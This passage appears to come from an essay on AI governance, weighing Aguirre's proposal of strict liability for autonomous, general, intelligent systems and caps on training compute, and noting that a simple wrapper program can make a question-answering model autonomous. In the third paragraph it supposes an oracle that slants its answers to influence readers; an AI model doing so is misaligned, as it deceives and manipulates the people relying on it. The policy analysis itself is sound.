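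Aguirre accepts much of Gwern's argument, including that companies and countries have strong incentives to build autonomous systems, and he wants governments to change those incentives. Under his proposal, developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Developers of more limited systems would get some protection from this liability. He also wants governments to track the computing power used for AI and set hard caps on the amount used to train or run a system.

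The liability rule targets systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, while the caps mostly limit capability, including that of some systems that would only answer questions. Autonomy is much easier to add than generality or intelligence. Tallinn's "master" program, which repeatedly queries a tool for instructions and carries them out, would make a general, intelligent question-answerer autonomous as well. A regulator would therefore have to monitor how people use a model after its release, as well as how its developer trained it.

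Aguirre's categories leave out the objective. They would allow a general, intelligent oracle that slants its answers to influence its readers, as long as people carried out its advice, but would restrict an autonomous system whose aims were entirely benign. He defends this restriction by arguing that many of the risks would remain even if developers could make AI systems reliably do what people want. For example, a few companies might still use obedient systems to take over most of the economy.
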